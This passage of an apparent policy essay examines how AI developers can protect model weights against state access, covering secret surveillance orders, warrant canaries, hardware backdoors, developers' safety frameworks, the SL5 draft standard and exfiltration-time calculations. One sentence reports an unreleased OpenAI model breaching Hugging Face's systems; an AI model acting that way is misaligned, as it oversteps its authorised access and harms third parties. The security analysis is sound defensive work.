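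Partial secrecy also has a drawback, because people guess at what they haven't been told. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher spread before it released the lattice papers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi) quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that the weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic over a result with no practical danger. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) instead blames the commentators for not waiting a few days for an orderly release. The cryptographers who reviewed the papers asked AI companies to share more in future, including which systems their models had failed to break. That seems a good compromise, since a list of failed attacks would help defenders decide what to rely on without helping attackers much.

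Goldwasser persuasively distinguishes between withholding a method and stopping the research. A short delay in publishing gives defenders time, but a pause in research helps them only if rivals pause too.

The American arrangement also raises the worry that critics have about China's rule. Part of the NSA's job is to break codes, and it learned about these weaknesses before almost anyone else. Its public call to upgrade is good evidence that it did not simply keep them for its own use. But upgrading protects only future messages, so an agency that had stored old encrypted traffic could still use the weaknesses to read it. No public evidence shows whether the NSA has tried.

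Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering a right to a first look at significant code-breaking discoveries made with AI, and security clearances for the people who do such work. The proposal is narrower than China's regulation, which covers ordinary flaws in all network products, and the US government has not adopted it.

A civilian agency would have less reason to exploit what it learned. But in June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

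### What companies can reveal about secret demands

Most large technology companies publish transparency reports showing how many government requests they received and how often they handed over data. These reports give exact numbers for ordinary police requests. For national security demands, US law lets companies report in bands. Every six months, a company can report different types of demand separately in bands of 1,000 or 500, or all of them together in bands of 250. Alternatively, it can publish one combined figure a year in bands of 100. The lowest band in every format starts at zero, so the most precise low figure a company can give is 0–99.

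Surveillance demands on new AI services may be even harder to track. Under the formats with separate categories, a company must wait 540 days before it counts the first surveillance order or directive for a new kind of service, so a directive that arrived soon after a chatbot's launch could stay out of the figures for that long. Twitter sued in 2014 to publish more exact numbers. It lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

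OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for users' data. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish company-wide reports that give the number of national security requests in ranges. Those reports mostly concern email and social media accounts, so readers cannot work out how many demands involved AI chats. The leading Chinese developers do not seem to publish comparable reports.

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has never received a certain kind of secret order. If the company receives such an order, it stops making the statement, and readers can infer why. Reddit stated in its 2014 report that it had never received a national security letter. It left the statement out of the next report, and the chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

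Warrant canaries rest on the legal theory that a government can order a company to keep quiet but cannot make it lie. No American court has decided whether this theory protects them. A judge might hold that removing a canary reveals what the gag order protects. Australia has banned canaries for one type of warrant, used to find journalists' sources, by making it a crime to disclose that such a warrant exists or does not exist.

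Canaries are also hard to interpret because a company may drop one after a change of lawyers or a redesign of its website. They are more informative when they describe specific acts. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lists things it has never done, such as giving anyone its customers' encryption keys or weakening its encryption at a government's request. An AI developer could make similar statements about copying its weights or altering a model in secret.

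A court challenge produces better evidence, but often only years later. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, challenged a national security letter in 2004. He could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and he could not reveal everything the FBI had asked for until 2015.

### If a developer finds a suspected backdoor in its own equipment

A security team may find a hidden access path that its own company agreed to. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software to search customers' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Yahoo's security team discovered the program in 2015 and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security resigned after learning that the chief executive had approved it. Yahoo called the report misleading. A developer can prepare by naming a lawyer whom the security team must consult before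 telling outsiders, although a gag order may prevent the lawyer from explaining the access path.

The team should preserve evidence before it tries to fix anything. Restarting a server erases its working memory, and installing the vendor's update may overwrite the suspicious firmware. If the weights are in immediate danger, the team can cut the server's network connection and leave the power on. It should then save:

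- the contents of memory, and a copy of the firmware read directly from its storage chip, since a compromised BMC could return a false copy
- recorded network traffic, and logs from other machines that an intruder on the server could not have edited
- purchase and shipping records, serial numbers, and the vendor's original update files with their signatures
- at least one affected machine left unrepaired, and if possible an unopened one from the same delivery

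If only one server in a delivery has the altered firmware, somebody probably changed it in transit or after installation, not at the factory. The team should record who handled each item and discuss the investigation on computers that do not depend on the suspect equipment. Removing a backdoor at once can warn the intruders before anyone traces them, as happened in Athens. But a developer whose model weights are at risk may have to give up the chance to trace the intruders, because watching them gives them more time to copy the weights.

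| Whom to tell | Why | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Usually only it can issue a fix | It may have planted the backdoor, or intruders may be reading its email |
| The cloud or data-centre company | It controls the hardware and many of the logs | Its own government may be responsible |
| An independent coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh | It can reach many vendors and set a deadline | The US government funds this one |
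| The home government's cybersecurity agency | It can warn others and may know of related cases | It may tell an intelligence agency that planted the flaw or wants to use it |
| Other customers | They may be exposed, and can check their own machines | Each new recipient makes a leak more likely |

For most flaws, the developer can sensibly start by having an outside laboratory confirm the finding, then tell the vendor and a coordinator together and agree on a publication date with them. It would tell the cybersecurity agency next, and then other customers once there is something useful they can do. If the evidence points to the vendor, the developer can report the flaw as an ordinary bug and keep its suspicions to itself until it has secured its own systems. If the evidence points to the developer's own government, a coordinator or laboratory in another country is more useful, but the developer's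 lawyers would first have to check whether secrecy or export laws restrict what it can send.

Legal deadlines may override this order. In the EU, a company has 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack once it decides the attack is material to investors.

A government may then ask the developer to stay quiet. The developer should get this in writing and ask whether it is an order and, if so, under which law. The developer can challenge an order in court. If it is only a request, the developer can refuse, or agree to stay quiet only until a fixed date.

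## How far should an AI developer plan for state access?

By the time a developer finds a suspicious server or receives a secret order, it has already decided who can copy its weights, where it keeps its encryption keys and which suppliers it depends on. The largest developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including theft of their models. Anthropic considers attackers backed by leading states, but neither it nor OpenAI names its own government as a threat.

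### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can do the work of large research teams, each developer be able to argue convincingly that theft of its weights will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thieves. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security of about SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies.

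Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level on its own, because a developer that paused to improve its security could fall behind rivals with weaker protections. It does plan to finish some ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of theft or sabotage.

Anthropic also recommends restricting what every insider can do, including the chief executive. Such controls would help if a government secretly won over an executive, because that person could not copy or alter a model alone. But Anthropic does not present them as protection from the US government. It wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and leaves open whether a developer's own government could be one of them. Anthropic designed its existing, more modest protections in 2025 to keep model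 weights from non-state attackers, and did not try to cover employees whom a state had compromised.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and restricted outbound connections. Its security section does not mention state attackers, compromised suppliers or the home government. Some of these measures would still hinder a state, but OpenAI does not give readers a way to judge how capable an attacker it expects to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, in August 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

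Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets several levels of protection against theft of model weights or tampering with them. The company adopted a level it calls 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this level supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google has reserved its Security Level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the framework.

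Google can also accept less than its recommended level if it protects a model at least as well as other developers protect similar ones. This is reasonable in a narrow sense, since a thief would take whichever copy is easier to steal, but it means that one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest. Meta and xAI also have frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the five companies' documents for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

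### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, published in March 2026, is much more specific. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The adversary is the one at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make isolation easier to bear. The main parts of the design are:

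- **An isolated network.** The computers used for the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can cover several sites if encrypted links join them.
- **Weight enclaves.** These are smaller isolated areas inside that network, each in a single building, for the systems that handle the weights directly. They run only code that the developer has tested and signed, so researchers cannot type in commands and try things out there.
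- **A cap on outbound traffic.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anything too big for the link has to travel on encrypted drives.
- **Controlled rooms.** Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, interlocking doors stop an intruder from following someone in, and two authorised people must always be present.

The cap could seriously hinder training. Developers sometimes spread a training run over several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, enclaves in different buildings could exchange data only slowly or by courier. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may be infeasible, and offer a daily exchange of drives as one speculative workaround.

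In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in it to measure the lost productivity. It did not focus on equally strong physical security, so the experiment tested only part of what the draft requires. Anthropic plans to move some inference (running finished models for users) into isolated environments soon.

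### Does the draft treat the home government as an adversary?

Thiergart and colleagues define the adversary as the world's most cyber-capable institutions. That description plainly fits the NSA, but they neither name the home government as an adversary nor exclude it. Much of their draft treats the US government as a possible helper. They take their specification for shielded racks from the NSA, along with the "Rule of Two", under which two encryption devices from different suppliers protect the same link. They suggest that NSA-certified encryptors may be preferable to commercial ones if the government cooperates, and raise the possibility that only government involvement can make staff vetting good enough. The contributors they thank include Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director.

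In practice, this is a plan for keeping out foreign states. The same defenses would obstruct a covert US operation, but only where the US government had not helped build them.

Using an NSA specification is not a problem in itself. The specification for shielded racks requires that they weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies, and any competent laboratory can measure whether a rack does this. But a buyer cannot measure whether an encryptor's designer kept a way in, and Dual_EC_DRBG showed that following a government standard does not rule this out. A developer that takes the SL5 definition literally could therefore adopt the NSA's shielding requirements but not rely solely on an NSA-certified encryptor.

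### RAND's inference centres and the Gladstone report

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a narrower design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. The most sensitive components have as few features as possible, and engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component meets its specification.

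These centres are easier to secure than a research laboratory because their software can stay fixed. Researchers change their code all the time, and nobody could prove every new version correct. RAND thinks organisations could build the centres now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The centres would have limited connectivity, software that is hard to change and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Many of the customers would presumably be agencies of the home government, so the design is a poor guide to keeping that government out.

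In 2025 Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security, took a bleaker view of existing facilities. It concluded that all the large new American data centres for AI were vulnerable to Chinese spying, as Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone said an unredacted version of its report had circulated in the White House. Its conclusion is compatible with RAND's, since a new kind of building could be secure even if none of the present ones is. But the vulnerability of every data centre would not show that China has entered any of them. Gladstone named one foreign adversary and took its findings to the home government, so its report does not help much in deciding whether a developer should guard against its home government as well as foreign adversaries.

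### How long would it take to copy the weights?

A developer that cannot verify its chips has to assume that one of its defences has already failed. The cap on outbound traffic is useful because it works even if an intruder controls every computer in the enclave. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the link out of the enclave carries at most 1 megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

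The same link carries about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The draft therefore suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

The estimate of 93 days is for an intruder who uses the whole link and copies every bit. An intruder who stored each number in half as many bits, with some loss of quality, would need 46 days. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had its own 1-megabit link, the intruder could take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. A developer should therefore set the limit for all copies together. An intruder who used only 5% of the link to avoid notice would need about five years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

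Some leaks, such as data hidden in a computer's radio emissions, are too small to block completely. A developer can judge which of them to tolerate by calculating how long it would take to copy a model through them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

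The cap does not protect small secrets. A one-megabyte document describing a new training method would cross the 1-megabit-per-second link in eight seconds, and an encryption key would take far less time. The cap also does not prevent sabotage, because an intruder may need to send only a short command into the enclave. A government with a valid order can also bypass the cap by collecting the drives.

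### When do two suppliers help?

The draft requires at least two encryptors in series on every link between sites. Whoever wants to read the traffic must then defeat both. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, and the two chances are independent, the probability that both fail is:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

Independence is the weak assumption. One government might be able to give both suppliers the same secret order. If there is a 2% chance of that, and otherwise the two devices fail independently, the probability becomes:

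2% + (98% × 0.25%) ≈ 2.2%

These figures are invented, but they show what is worth paying for.

| Arrangement | Chance that an outsider can read the link |
|---|---|
| One encryptor | 5% |
| Two encryptors, fully independent | 0.25% |
| Two encryptors, with a 2% chance that one order reaches both suppliers | 2.2% |
| Three encryptors, with a 2% chance that one order reaches all the suppliers | 2.0% |
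| Two encryptors, with that chance cut to 0.2% | 0.45% |

Adding a third supplier in the same country barely reduces the risk. Moving the second supplier to a country that does not share orders with the first supplier's country cuts it by about four fifths. Thiergart and colleagues require different manufacturers, but not different jurisdictions. Two manufacturers can also share a chip, a software library or an encryption algorithm, and a flaw in any of these would have the same effect as a shared order.

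Using different suppliers can also increase the risk of theft. The two encryptors help because an attacker must compromise both. If a developer instead bought half its servers from each of two makers and put the weights on all of them, an attacker would need to compromise only one maker. If each maker independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the risk with a single maker. Splitting the purchase would, however, reduce the risk of losing the whole cluster, because a government that disabled one maker's servers would leave the other half running.

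Two encryptors in series have the opposite drawback: either one can cut the link, although the traffic stays secret unless both fail. A developer should therefore decide whether it is more concerned about theft or shutdown before it splits its orders among suppliers. It may not have that choice for accelerators, since few companies make competitive ones.

### Split authority and data a state cannot demand

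Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, with cryptography enforcing the rule. For example, each person might hold part of a key that works only when both parts are present. This is a good defence against a bribed employee but a weaker one against the home state, which can order both employees to cooperate. To resist such an order, the developer would have to give one part of the key to a separate organisation abroad. As with licences that keep a chip running, that organisation or its government could then block the developer's own work.

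Split authority still offers some protection against a secret order, because more people have to know about it. Two engineers and a lawyer are more likely to question an unlawful demand than one executive acting alone.

A developer cannot hand over chats it has deleted or never been able to read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference* uses confidential computing to hide the weights and the user's data from the company hosting the service. The processor still has to decrypt both, because methods of computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing is a weak barrier against a host state with physical access, but it is useful against a request to the hosting company for readable copies.

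Holding less data conflicts with other kinds of safety. A developer that cannot read chats will find it harder to catch users who are planning attacks. Anthropic's plan to log all its critical development work would help it detect an intruder, but would also create a detailed record that a court could order it to produce. Short retention periods are a reasonable compromise for users' chats, but make less sense for logs of who has handled the weights, since some intrusions go unnoticed for years. A developer also cannot avoid storing its own weights somewhere.

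Before an order arrives, a company is generally legally free to design a system that collects little data. Deleting data after an order for it has arrived could be a crime, and a company that has received a British technical capability notice may have to keep the ability to comply.

### Should a developer rely on its home state?

Many proposals for AI security assume that the developer and its government are on the same side. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to bring American AI up to SL5. A government can investigate job applicants in ways that a company legally cannot, warn of foreign operations, and supply equipment that is not on the open market. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a company left to itself will probably spend too little on preventing theft, because part of the harm falls on national security and on its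 competitors. Mitch, Malone and colleagues, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways of dividing the work between government and industry.

Supporters can also argue that elected officials and courts have more democratic legitimacy than a company's executives to decide when national security justifies access to a system.

Government help with security can itself become an access path. An agency that vets the staff, certifies the encryptors and reviews the building's plans learns how to get in. It can also put pressure on the developer by withdrawing a clearance that an engineer needs to work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government customer can turn against a supplier it relies on. Foreign users have no vote in the developer's home country, so an appeal to democracy gives them little reassurance.

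A supporter of government help could reply that a developer without it is likely to lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, which answers to no court the developer can use. The home state can already demand much of what it would learn by helping. This reply is fairly convincing about theft, but less so about secret changes to a model, because no court has clearly held that the US government can order them. A developer can get most of the benefit by accepting help that it can check, such as threat warnings and shielding specifications, while keeping control of who enters the enclave and who signs the code.

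### Should it treat all covert access alike?

Others would close every hidden access path, whoever put it there. Their main argument is that an outsider can take over such a path, as happened in the Juniper case, so a developer that tolerated one for its own government could lose its weights to another government.

Planning for state access now appears in ordinary compliance catalogues. STIGViewer's *State-Sponsored Espionage* reproduces a measure from the Secure Controls Framework, a public list of security controls, under which an organisation limits the host government's ability to use its technology for espionage or cyberwarfare.

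This position faces its own objection, which is that it undermines democratic legitimacy. If a legislature has authorised secret surveillance and a court has approved it, a company that designs its systems to defeat that surveillance is overruling both. The design would also benefit foreign spies and criminals among the company's users.

The best answer to this objection is that a developer can obey valid orders it receives and still find and close every hidden access path. The state then has to approach the developer instead of going through a supplier, and the developer can check the order and challenge it in court. This is only a partial answer, because some laws also let governments give secret orders to suppliers. But a law that lets a government ask for access does not usually require everyone else to leave a way in. A legislature that wants to impose that duty can debate it openly.

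Planning for state access costs less than it seems, because most of the work is the same whichever state the developer fears. A traffic cap, for example, slows an American intruder as much as a Chinese one. The expensive additions are those aimed only at the home state, such as foreign suppliers and key holders abroad. These are probably not worth it for most developers, because they could delay a project by years and would give other governments a way to interfere.

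### Should it assume that a determined state will get in?

If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right that no system can seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, a developer should spend less on prevention and more on detecting intrusions, limiting the damage and rebuilding afterwards.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains why this is difficult. AI clusters may move data too fast for the monitoring that works on ordinary office networks. Stopping a cluster to investigate is also expensive. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $4.8 million a day, assuming $2 an hour each, so a few false alarms could make managers reluctant to act on a real one.

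A more basic problem is that nobody can recover stolen weights. The developer can change its passwords and replace its servers afterward, but the thief still has a copy of the model.

Defenders of this approach can reply that monitoring can focus on the few slow links out of an enclave, where there is much less traffic to examine than across the whole cluster. This is a good reply, but it depends on the developer having already built the enclave and capped the links. A team has a reasonable chance of noticing a theft that takes 93 days, but over an unrestricted 100-gigabit link the same theft would take 80 seconds.

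Planning for recovery makes much more sense for sabotage. If someone tampers with a training run, the developer can return to a copy from before the tampering, provided it kept one and can tell which copy is clean. In relevant recent work, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It also now cryptographically signs all the text its models exchange internally, which has already revealed one harmless fault.

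None of this helps much against a secret order to a cloud company, because the evidence may be on machines the developer cannot inspect.

Treating all covert access alike seems the best rule for designing the systems, because the developer does not have to guess which state is behind an intrusion. The developer can add government help and recovery plans to this rule. It should not let a helpful agency persuade it to leave an access path open, or use the strength of the most capable states as an excuse for weak defences against the others.

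### A plan in three tiers

The first steps are sensible under all three positions, and a developer can take them within months:

- Require two people to approve any copying of weights and any signing of a release.
- Cap outbound traffic from the machines that hold weights. Anthropic introduced both this and two-person approval in 2025, against much weaker attackers than states.
- Delete users' chats as soon as the law and safety monitoring allow.
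- List the critical suppliers, the parts they share and the governments that can give each of them orders.
- Keep the most valuable weights in as few countries as possible, since each host state has physical power over its copy.
- Store clean copies of models offline.
- Decide in advance who receives a state's demands, and which kinds the company would contest.

A developer can draw on existing analysis to work out the technical measures. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, analyses threats to AI infrastructure and gaps in its security.

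The steps in the second tier take years, so the developer has to start them before it knows whether it will need them. It can build rooms that are ready for shielding, negotiate security features with chip designers, find a second supplier for critical equipment, and begin vetting the people who might later handle the weights. It can also run a small isolated network to learn how much isolation slows researchers down. RAND argued in 2024 that adequate security would require developers to start investing immediately and to spend well above what they were on course to spend.

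IAPS notes that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later, and that some security can't be added later at all. Suppose shielding costs $50 million during construction and $300 million afterwards. Building it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 50 ÷ 300, or about 17%. The real threshold would be lower, because adding shielding later also means shutting down part of the data centre.

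The third tier is full isolation, with weight enclaves, couriers carrying encrypted drives and two people in the room at all times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protection against highly capable states could also restrict remote work, travel and communication. Some researchers would leave, and the rest would work more slowly. A developer selling an ordinary chatbot should not adopt this tier. It becomes reasonable when a stolen or altered model could change the balance of power between states, for example because it can do most of a leading laboratory's research by itself.

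That point may arrive before the necessary security is in place. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to improve its security broadly by July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A developer whose model is ready before its security can delay the model or accept the risk. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

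Smaller developers that rent their computers cannot build most of the second and third tiers. They could put one especially valuable model in a secure inference centre that somebody else runs, if such centres become available. They would then need to find out which governments can give orders to the owner and who holds the keys.
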